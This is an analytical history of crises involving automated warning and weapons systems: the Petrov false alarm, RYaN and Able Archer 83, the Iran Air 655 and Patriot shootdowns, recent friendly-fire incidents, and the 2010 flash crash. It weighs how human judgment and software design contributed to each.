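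Petrov had several reasons to think the alarm was false. He had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, not five. Operators who checked the telescope picture saw no missiles, ground radars detected nothing, and the satellite system was new. The lack of radar detections in the first minutes meant little, because ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, well into its flight. The small number of missiles was better evidence, but relying on it required a guess about American strategy. Some Soviet leaders feared a small, sudden strike on their command posts, and an officer who dismissed every small attack would have missed such a strike.

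It is also doubtful that Petrov alone kept the alarm from leading to war. At least three higher command centres, the last at the General Staff, had to assess a warning. Soviet forces in 1983 were organised mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate. (Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation even if the leaders were dead, was still in development.) After a satellite warning, the leadership could have issued a preliminary command to ready the missiles, but would not have launched them until there were nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. According to a CIA paper that the National Security Archive published in 2025, however, the Soviet Union did have a doctrine of launch on warning. In either case, several senior people would have had to believe a year-old system's report of five missiles.

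Petrov's account became public about a decade later and varied between interviews. In some he stressed his reasons, while in others he described a gut feeling and odds of about fifty-fifty. The PIR Center, a Russian research institute, asked in *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) whether the story was fact or fiction. The main points are solid enough, since other Soviet officers also described the alarm, but his exact thoughts that night are too uncertain to support a theory of human judgment.

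One success is weak evidence of how often people succeed. If officers in Petrov's position correctly dismissed only one false alarm in twenty, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing a success in the one case we examine. The case is also a biased sample, since we study it because it ended well. It does show that a person can use knowledge that a program lacks, such as what a real attack would probably look like and how far to trust a new machine. Petrov was an engineer who had worked with the system since its early days. An officer who knew only what the screen showed might have had no reason to doubt it.

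### Operation RYaN

The satellites watched for missiles in flight, but the Soviet Union also tried to detect an attack before launch by watching how Western governments behaved. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began collecting signs of a surprise nuclear attack under the name RYaN, a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack". Yuri Andropov, the KGB's chairman at the time, became the country's leader in November 1982. Many Soviet commanders had lived through the German surprise attack of 1941 and did not want to miss the signs again. CIA historian Benjamin Fischer concluded in a study (CIA, 1997) that their fears were closer to genuine than to propaganda.

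The most detailed account is *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) by the historian Simon Miles, which draws on archives across Eastern Europe. In February 1983, the KGB sent preliminary instructions and lists of indicators to some of its foreign stations. The signs its planners considered included unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials leaving dinners abruptly, blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock, and museums closing to move their artefacts to safety.

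An instruction like this can produce the signs it is meant to detect. Moscow asks its stations for evidence that the West is preparing an attack. Officers abroad send whatever fits, because they have to report alarming information even if they doubt it. Reports from a dozen capitals then reach Moscow together and seem to confirm one another, although all were written in response to the same request. Leaders become more worried and ask for more reports.

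Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, later described part of this. His station ignored the request until it became clear that Moscow was serious. In the summer of 1983 it sent reports that he thought might have fed the fear. He had never believed in the threat, but his superiors could not see that doubt in the reports.

A long list makes the problem worse even if every report is accurate. The final version of RYaN's list, which the Warsaw Pact services agreed on only in 1986, had 292 indicators. Suppose that each has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in any given week for an innocent reason, independently of the others. The chance that at least one appears is

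1 − 0.99²⁹² ≈ 0.95,

or 95 per cent. Five or more would appear together in about one week out of six. An analyst who didn't know this background rate could take an ordinary week for the start of a war. And since the stations had orders to look for signs of attack rather than signs of calm, the reports could raise Moscow's estimate much more easily than they could lower it.

### The computer that scored the balance of power

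The KGB also wanted a computer program to weigh the evidence. The main Western source for this is *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1990). According to the review, the program was supposed to measure the balance of power objectively and warn when the Soviet Union had fallen so far behind that striking first might be justified.

*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015), which published the declassified review, describes a Soviet computer program with a database of 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* reports that more than 200 KGB employees entered new data. The program expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. A score of 60 counted as safe, but by 1984 the score had fallen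 to 45.

The program's weakness was its central assumption that the United States would be tempted to attack if the Soviet Union became weak enough. A low score therefore looked like a warning of war, even though it measured strength and included little about American intentions. Slow economic decline could push the score into the range that signaled danger without any hostile act. The KGB also had no real first strike to check the threshold of 60 against.

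The review states that the Soviets were "highly dependent" on the RYaN model during the war scare, but Miles finds the opposite. Staff at the KGB research institute that housed the project were still arguing about which factors to include. A month before the November exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told his East German colleagues that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign spies, considered RYaN a "burdensome waste of time".

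The two accounts conflict less if we consider the computer program separately from the people gathering intelligence. KGB stations were certainly collecting indicators in 1983, and this could have raised anxiety without any software. There is much less evidence that the program influenced a decision that autumn, and the score of 45 dates from 1984.

### Able Archer 83

Each November, NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Staffs exchanged messages about an imaginary war, and hardly any troops moved. In the 1983 scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes.

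A British intelligence summary, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exercise, describes new message formats that year for the move to nuclear war. In earlier years the imaginary forces had started at full alert, but this time messages took them through each stage, from normal readiness upwards. Jones and colleagues add that some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads, and that an earlier exercise in the same series had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence. The White House kept President Reagan and other senior figures out of the exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

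The State Department's note also reproduces the board's list of Soviet responses:

- Elements of at least two air armies, in East Germany and Poland, went on alert several days before the exercise began.
- Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them.
- Soviet units suspended all flights from 4 to 10 November except for intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.
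- Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archers.
- On 8 or 9 November, Moscow told KGB stations in Western Europe to report on increased alert at American bases.

Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then in charge of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, gave his own account in a letter he wrote on retiring in January 1989. The State Department published the letter in an appendix to the same official history, *Editorial Note* (2021), but removed the appendix in 2025, after courts had upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original. On the morning of 5 November, Perroots read a report that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert. If the order applied to all of them, at least 108 aircraft were armed and ready to take off within thirty minutes. One squadron had asked to fly without its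 jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight problem. His analysts took this to mean that the squadron was loading weapons it had never carried before.

Perroots told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the activity was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether they should raise the readiness of real American forces. Perroots said there was too little evidence to justify that and advised him to watch and wait. A fuller report, which described Soviet preparations "for immediate use of nuclear weapons", arrived only on 2 December. Perroots later wrote that he was uncertain what advice he would have given if he had known this in November.

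The board called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", which seems fair. He was right about why the Soviet aircraft were on alert, but he stayed calm partly because the worst information had not reached him. That makes him a less reassuring example than Petrov, who had reasons to think the computer was wrong.

### How close was it?

Both sides of the dispute agree that relations were very bad, that Soviet leaders worried the military balance was turning against them, and that the KGB was looking for signs of a surprise attack. They also agree that some Soviet air units went on elevated alert during Able Archer, that nobody detected a general mobilisation, and that the United States did not raise its own alert in return. Neither side disputes that there is no known document in which Soviet leaders considered striking first because of the exercise. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting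 Nuclear War*, an introduction to RYaN files from East Germany, treats the growing Soviet nervousness after 1979 as undisputed and leaves open only whether it was warranted.

The disagreement is over what the alert meant. The board thought it strongly suggested that Soviet commanders may have seriously feared a real attack under cover of the exercise, though it admitted that "the depth of that concern is difficult to gauge". It concluded that in 1983 the United States may have inadvertently put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". An article in the Soviet General Staff's journal, which the National Security Archive also published, gives the board's view some support. In it, a colonel wrote in February 1984 that it was hard to tell NATO's recent exercises from real preparations for large-scale aggression.

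Miles replies that the people who would have ordered a Soviet strike hardly noticed Able Archer. The Politburo, the group of top party leaders whose approval a first strike required, next met on 15 November and discussed domestic matters, whereas it had met within a day or so when the airliner crisis broke in September. Soviet officers monitored NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order to fire. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of war. Miles also dates the end of the alert to 9 November, the day the exercise moved to simulated nuclear use, when frightened commanders would have been unlikely to relax. The board dated it to 11 November, which weakens this point.

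Miles argues in War on the Rocks that the incomplete report about the aircraft's equipment does not prove that anyone had loaded live nuclear weapons. He also objects that most claims of a near-war go back to Gordievsky. Perroots's letter partly supports Miles, since it notes that Gordievsky knew nothing of the military alert. But the evidence for the alert does not depend on Gordievsky, because American intelligence detected it separately.

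Miles makes the stronger case about the leadership. His evidence about air commanders is weaker, because many of the relevant Russian archives remain closed and retired officers have reasons to deny that they panicked. Most likely, some commanders took serious precautions in case the exercise was a cover for an attack, while their political leaders did not expect one. If so, the world was not minutes from war in November 1983, but a strong American reaction could have made the situation much more dangerous.

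The board's most useful criticism was of the analysts' method. In May 1984 American analysts said that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". They reasoned that a frightened Soviet Union would have shown more signs of preparation, but they also assumed that units they knew nothing about were not on alert. The board wanted analysts to estimate how likely each explanation was and how much harm wrongly rejecting it would do. Even if there was only a 20 per cent chance that the fear was real, it would have been wiser to act as though it might be if wrongly dismissing it would do ten times as much harm as wrongly accepting it.

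### Coupling through observation

No cable ran between NATO's command posts and the Soviet air armies, yet what one did changed what the other did. Rivals' forces are coupled in this way whenever each adjusts its readiness to what it sees of the other's. A simple model shows when this gets out of hand. Say that an exercise raises NATO's apparent readiness by 10 points. The Warsaw Pact raises its own by b times the total increase it sees, and NATO responds to that by a further a times what it sees, and so on. If a × b is below 1, the increase in NATO's readiness eventually settles at

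10 ÷ (1 − a × b).

If a × b is 1 or more, readiness keeps rising until someone changes the rule or runs out of forces.

| NATO's response (a) | Warsaw Pact's response (b) | NATO's final increase | Warsaw Pact's final increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 17 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 28 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 40 | 60 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | no limit | no limit |

The numbers are invented, and real governments do not follow fixed multipliers. But the first row roughly matches Perroots's decision not to respond, which stopped the loop after one round, whatever the Soviet commanders were thinking. The fourth row shows that one nervous side does not necessarily cause runaway escalation if the other is restrained, although both end up on a much higher alert. In the last row, each side adds only 10 per cent to what it sees and would probably consider that prudent.

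The speed of each round matters as much as its size. In 1983 the Americans needed days to notice that Soviet flights had been suspended, partly because a Soviet holiday could explain the suspension, and weeks to learn the extent of the alert. The exercise was over before a second round could begin. This unplanned delay came from slow processing, strict secrecy and a distribution list that left out the people in the field. Officials afterwards tried to remove it, and Perroots himself fixed the gap in distribution.

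AI software that translates intercepted messages, counts aircraft in satellite photographs and merges the results could have put the report of nuclear preparations on Perroots's desk on 5 November, just as Minter was asking whether to raise the alert. This might have made things worse. It might also have helped, because a complete picture would have shown that no other Soviet strategic forces had adopted such a posture, as the CIA's reply to Perroots's letter notes. The effect depends largely on what people ask the software to look for. A model that searches only for preparations for attack would repeat RYaN's mistake faster, and if a rival's software did the same, each side's software might count the other side's precautions as fresh evidence of a planned attack.

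A better warning display would put both sides' movements on one timeline. Minter would then have seen that the Soviet aircraft went on alert on 2 November, the day that, according to the British summary, his own side's exercise began.

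## Air-defence systems that shot down the wrong aircraft, 1988 and 2003

The officers who handled false missile warnings had a few minutes to compare sensors. Air-defence crews make similar judgments with a weapon ready to fire, sometimes within a minute. In 1988 the crew of an American warship misread correct computer data and shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that their software had misclassified as missiles.

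### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines a powerful radar with computers that track aircraft, display them and guide missiles. At 10:17 local time an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that served both airliners and fighters. The Vincennes detected it almost at once and hit it with two missiles seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board.

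Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which appeared as the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered:

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | Mode III only, which airliners use | Also Mode II, with a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
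| Altitude at firing | About 12,950 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Course | Steady, inside a civilian airway | Turning to attack |

The first error on the Vincennes was misidentifying the airliner. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a radio query to an aircraft, whose transponder replies with a code. One operator had a separate device for these queries and had to move its search zone by hand to follow the target. He left the zone on Bandar Abbas after the airliner took off. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so the device may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The device briefly showed the Mode II code, and the operator announced a possible F-14. Someone then typed "F-14" next to the airliner's symbol on a large shared screen, where the label looked much like data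 although it was a guess.

The captain, Will Rogers, held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, partly because it was not emitting any fighter radar signals. At about 15 miles, a sailor began reporting over the internal circuit that it was descending, although the sailor's console should have shown it climbing. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large screens in front of him could not show live altitude. His air-defence adviser had the altitude on his own console but passed on the shouted reports without checking, and later testified that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers fired when the aircraft was about 10 miles away.

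Two medical officers suggested that the sailor had unconsciously rejected data that did not fit the attack he expected. Jeffrey Ding describes another possible explanation, which Navy captain Kristen Dotterway reconstructed. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474, and a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, tracked it as 4131. Aegis merged the two tracks under 4131 without alerting anyone, and 4474 went to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then looked up 4474 would have seen a different plane descending.

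Fogarty's timeline gives this some support. About two minutes before the ship fired its missiles, an operator called up 4474 and got data for an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew attributed to the airliner. But the number disappeared from the system forty seconds later, probably before most of the reports of a descent, so it may not explain them all.

The captain of the Sides, 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft to be no threat because it was not going to pass close to his ship, it emitted no fighter radar signals, and he thought F-14s had little ability to attack ships. His decision was easier than Rogers's, since he was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not flying towards him. An officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

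Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, wrote that the last report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this one report had been decisive, because an unknown aircraft from a military airfield was still approaching at five or six miles a minute and ignoring warnings.

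Crowe was right that no single reading proved the aircraft was civilian, but crews' experience probably led them to underestimate the chance that it was. In the month before, American ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, and only two of those aircraft were airliners. Crews had therefore learned that the aircraft they challenged were nearly always military, even though many of those overhead were civilian. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Oman control centre in a single week that July. The radio warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for, so the airliner's silence was weaker evidence of hostility than it seemed.

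### The Patriot batteries

The Patriot is a ground-based system of radars, computers and interceptor missiles. In 2003 it was used to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. The software classified objects by how they flew and whether they answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. In automatic mode it could also fire unless an operator stopped it. When the crew decided whether to fire, they could overrule the software's classification, but they had little time or information to do so.

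In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that the descending jet met them. The jet did not answer an encrypted IFF query, known as Mode 4, most likely because of a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, followed their rules of engagement and fired, killing both airmen.

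Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which may have made the codes harder to obtain. Without that equipment, the crew also lacked a wider picture of the aircraft around them. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, they would not have saved this aircraft. Waiting probably would have saved it, since the inquiry judged that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. However, the Army had trained its crews to engage early and trust the system.

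Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody was hurt. About a week after that, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names him as Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the software had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. When several Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could combine into a false missile track, which crews called a ghost track.

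The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the American defence secretary, found that Mode 4 had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The board also found that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, because systems such as Patriot and Aegis did not reliably share or match their tracks.

The panel still considered the Patriot a success against missiles. Crews engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended, and almost certainly stopped at least eight. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same thirty days, or more than 4,000 for every missile. If the software wrongly labelled one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the "missiles" on the screens would be friendly aircraft.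 Of the eleven targets that Patriots actually engaged, two were friendly aircraft.

The panel recommended giving operators more control. This would probably have helped in Kuwait, but the crew of the Vincennes already had control and trusted one another's reports over the computer's correct data. More control helps only if operators can see the evidence behind a classification and have time to check it. Crowe asked the Navy to examine adding a "climbing" or "descending" label to the large screens, and the Patriot crews needed a link to a wider picture of the airspace.

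### Could better software development have prevented this?

Time magazine reported in 1988 that blame for shooting down the airliner had fallen on the men and not the machines. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that the decisive mistakes came years earlier, when contractors designed the software with too little input from the people who would use it. The American military usually bought software by the waterfall method, in which officials fixed the requirements, contractors then designed and built the system, and users tested it near the end, when changes were slow and expensive. Ding argues that this method produces confusing displays, hides some dangers until combat and leaves others uncorrected even after someone finds them.

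Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the Aegis contractor RCA in the mid-1970s, had served on ships with earlier systems of this kind. He wanted the Aegis display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He recalls screaming at his boss about it, but the system went to sea without the indicator. Operators had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper during combat. Jaffe also recalls that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting of a few hours. Government auditors found that later tests were unrealistic, partly because crews could work out when and from where a mock attack would come.

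Ding's account of the Patriot draws on John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who studied the system for decades. Hawley traced many of the crews' apparent failings to decisions that designers, testers and commanders had made years earlier. Operational testing had already shown that the software might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or taught crews about it. Engineers had also known about the fault behind an earlier Patriot failure. In 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, after a timing error had built up in a battery's computer. Engineers had written a fix but did not treat it as urgent, because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

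Perrow would expect these accidents to come from small failures that interact in ways nobody foresaw. The known facts give each theory something:

| Fault | Did anyone know about it beforehand? | Better fit |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis had no climb-or-descend indicator | Yes, Jaffe had asked for one | Ding |
| Aegis reused the airliner's track number | Designers could have foreseen the risk, but hardly the coincidence | Both |
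| Patriot mistook aircraft for anti-radiation missiles | Yes, from testing | Ding |
| Mode 4 often failed | Yes, from exercises | Ding |
| The Tornado's transponder failed without a warning | Apparently not | Perrow |
| Nearby Patriot radars created ghost tracks | Probably not | Perrow |

Ding is right that the Tornado shootdown was preventable. It resembles a textbook normal accident, since a silent power failure, missing codes, missing communications equipment and broad criteria all coincided, but correcting the criteria alone would probably have prevented it, and testers had already identified that danger. The F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory better, as Ding accepts, because developers would have struggled to discover the ghost tracks before the war.

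Ding's theory also has weaknesses. The waterfall method produced the Patriot software that stopped Iraqi missiles too, so the method alone is not enough to predict failure. The missing indicator might not have changed the outcome on the Vincennes, because the adviser did not look at the altitude his console already showed.

Besides the Vincennes and the Patriots, Ding studied the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which hit a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, after touch-screen steering controls confused its crew. The only contrasting success he found was the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, when an Air Force team that worked closely with users repaired overloaded flight-planning software within twelve hours. That operation lasted 17 days, and a software failure would have been less likely to kill anyone than in the other cases. Ding doubts that such continuous updating suits nuclear command and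 control.

Neither Aegis nor the Patriot relied on machine learning in these cases. British investigators could examine the Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles and conclude that they were too broad. A classifier trained on examples may have no written criteria to examine, so its developers would have to discover by testing that it confuses descending jets with missiles. They are more likely to discover this if someone who has served in a battery tells them to test descending jets with failed transponders. User feedback therefore becomes more valuable, but also harder to act on safely, because retraining a model to fix one mistake can introduce others, and each new version needs fresh tests.

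### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

American forces and their partners have again shot down friendly aircraft during the war with Iran that began in 2026. On 2 March three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. According to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the American command for the region, Kuwaiti air defences shot down the fighters by mistake during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones.

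At least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 probably shot down the three U.S. F-15Es, people familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine, although the incident had sounded like another failure of a ground battery. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that the fighter may have fired several missiles while responding to Iranian drones. Air Data News later reported that neither government had publicly confirmed which weapon or aircraft was involved.

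On 4 December an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. Two days later, Pitas and Lang (2026) reported in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* that a preliminary American assessment attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. A full investigation continues. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18, as Toropin (2026) notes in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*.

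None of these public accounts covers what the people who fired saw on their displays or whether software contributed. The losses show that misidentification remains a problem between allies and even within one air force, but they are not yet enough to decide between Ding and Perrow.

### If the aircraft had belonged to a nuclear-armed rival

Although Britain and the United States shared witness statements, wreckage and the Tornado's flight recorder, the British summary took fourteen months to appear. Rivals would probably each hold part of the evidence. In 1988 the United States had the Aegis tapes, while Iran was the best source for the wreckage, the flight recorder and the passenger list. Fogarty's team asked for these through diplomatic channels but did not have them for the investigation.

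The first official account would probably be wrong even if everyone were honest. Twenty-five minutes after its missiles hit, the Vincennes reported that it had shot down an F-14. More than seven hours later, the American headquarters in the Gulf still called the aircraft a probable F-14, although it knew by then that an airliner was overdue in Dubai. Analysts had preliminary results from the tapes by 8 July, five days after the shootdown, but the Pentagon did not approve the report until 19 August. If a rival's leaders had called Washington in the first hours, they would have heard a false account and might have taken the later correction as proof that the Americans had lied. Iran did accuse the United States of shooting the airliner down deliberately, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported, even though Washington had apologised and offered compensation.

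Rogers fired on purpose, so any retaliation would have been inadvertent rather than accidental escalation. The risk would also have depended on the type of aircraft. If he had shot down a Russian radar plane during a crisis, Moscow would have lost some of its ability to monitor the area and might have seen this as the first step in a larger attack. The F-16 pilot's mistake could have been as dangerous if the radar had belonged to a rival. The rival's commanders would have seen a precise strike on their air defences, which is how many air campaigns begin.

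Still, a shootdown need not lead to war. Nobody retaliated with force when the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner in 1983. But Petrov's false alarm came only 25 days later, when each side had more reason to fear the other and therefore to believe a warning.

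## The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010 and automated trading

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. No economic news explained the drop. Computer programs did much of the trading that day, and each followed rules its owner had written without knowing the others' rules. The episode, now called the flash crash, shows how automated systems can push one another towards a result none of their owners wanted. It is also the model for the idea of a "flash war" between armed forces.

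### How the crash unfolded

Two American regulators investigated the crash: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. Their staffs released a full report on 30 September 2010, and Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints its summary. The trouble began with the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole market or to insure against a fall. Worries about Greek debt had depressed prices since the morning, and by 2:30 p.m. standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

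At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth $4.1 billion to protect the value of the shares it held. Its program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took twenty minutes. The company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using a mix of manual trading and programs that also took account of price and time.

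The selling program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, which created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within thousandths of a second and seldom hold much for long, were among the first buyers. They soon had more contracts than they wanted and began selling them, often to one another. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the selling program would aim to sell 900 in the next. If other programs then passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 30,000, the selling program would aim to sell 2,700, although no new buyer had appeared.

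| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The large sale began |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini fell about 3%, and high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they had built up |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, and the price fell another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds |
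| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, and the price soon began to rise |
| About 2:51 | The large sale ended |
| About 3:00 | Most shares were back near their normal prices |

Arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price gaps between markets, spread the fall in futures prices to shares by buying the cheap futures and selling matching shares. Many share-trading firms had programs that stopped automatically when prices moved too far, and staff then had to decide whether to restart them. Staff wondered whether the data were wrong and whether the exchanges would later cancel their trades. Some feared "a cataclysmic event" that they had not yet heard about.

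Many of these firms withdrew, so some orders to sell at any price had no real buyers. They were filled by placeholder offers to buy, which firms had posted at absurd prices because the rules required them to quote something. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and were back near $40 within four minutes. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. But over 98 per cent of the shares traded that day changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price.

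### What caused it

CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, objected to the attention on one customer. It said the order was a genuine hedge and made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while it ran. These percentages are a weak defence, because the programs passing contracts back and forth had inflated the volume. A better comparison is between the size of the order and the amount the market's middlemen were willing to hold.

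In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues measured this using records from more than 15,000 trading accounts, sixteen of which they classified as high-frequency traders. Together, the high-frequency traders and the slower middlemen never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, less than a twelfth of the order. The high-frequency traders did not change how they traded as the price fell, but the slower middlemen did.

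High-frequency traders probably did not start the crash, but their normal behaviour gave little protection against it. In the three days before, they made about 34 per cent of all purchases in which a buyer accepted a seller's posted price, and 58 per cent of those made just before a price rise. They were good at taking an old price before it disappeared, which produces a lot of trading but does not absorb a large sale.

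The size of the order alone cannot explain the crash either. The program sold only about 35,000 contracts before the pause, so it must have sold most of the remaining 40,000 in about six minutes afterwards, while prices were rising. The market absorbed this faster selling because buyers had returned.

Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, put more weight on the links between markets. An INSEAD Knowledge article on their research reports that prices for the same shares stopped matching across trading venues just before the crash, and that the first shares to show this were also the first to crash. When arbitrage breaks down, a seller can reach only the buyers in one venue. On this account, the links that spread the fall also gave sellers access to buyers who might have stopped it. The evidence is only suggestive, as Menkveld and Yueshen acknowledge, but it is a reason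 to be careful about cutting connections to make systems safer.

In April 2015 the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. It alleged that he had contributed to the conditions behind the crash. According to CFTC's *Release Number 7480-16*, Sarao admitted manipulating the market on at least twelve days, including 6 May 2010. A court ordered him to pay about $38.6 million and banned him from trading. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) attributes the light sentence to his help in identifying other cheats.

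Sarao could have manipulated the market that day without causing the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the full record of orders and thought it "highly unlikely" that he caused it. His fake orders were far from the current price, and orders at that distance had almost no effect on later prices. They also compared the crash with 9 August 2011, when the exchange handled record message traffic in a similarly anxious market and no such crash occurred, so heavy traffic alone was not enough to cause one.

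The evidence best supports the regulators' explanation that a very large, badly paced sale hit a market already short of buyers. This resembles one of Perrow's normal accidents, except that hardly any part failed. The selling program followed its settings, the high-frequency programs traded as usual, and the exchange's controls operated as designed. Testing each program separately might not have revealed a problem.

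### Did the pause stop the fall?

A circuit breaker is a rule or device that automatically halts a process when it moves too far or too fast. The futures exchange's breaker paused E-mini trading for five seconds when a trade was about to set off a chain of automatic orders that would move the price more than six index points. During the pause, traders could add, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened trading with an auction. The breaker had already halted E-mini trading several times during the financial crisis of autumn 2008.

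The five-second pause was long for programs that act in milliseconds, but it gave people hardly any time to think. It probably helped by collecting orders for the auction, so that buyers and sellers could trade at one price.

Aldrich and colleagues suggested another explanation for the recovery, that traders may have returned because they could again tell which prices were current. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label these reports as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation tentative, and the pause in trading may have been necessary before the data could catch up. The pause and the labelling came within seconds of each other, so one crash is not enough to separate their effects.

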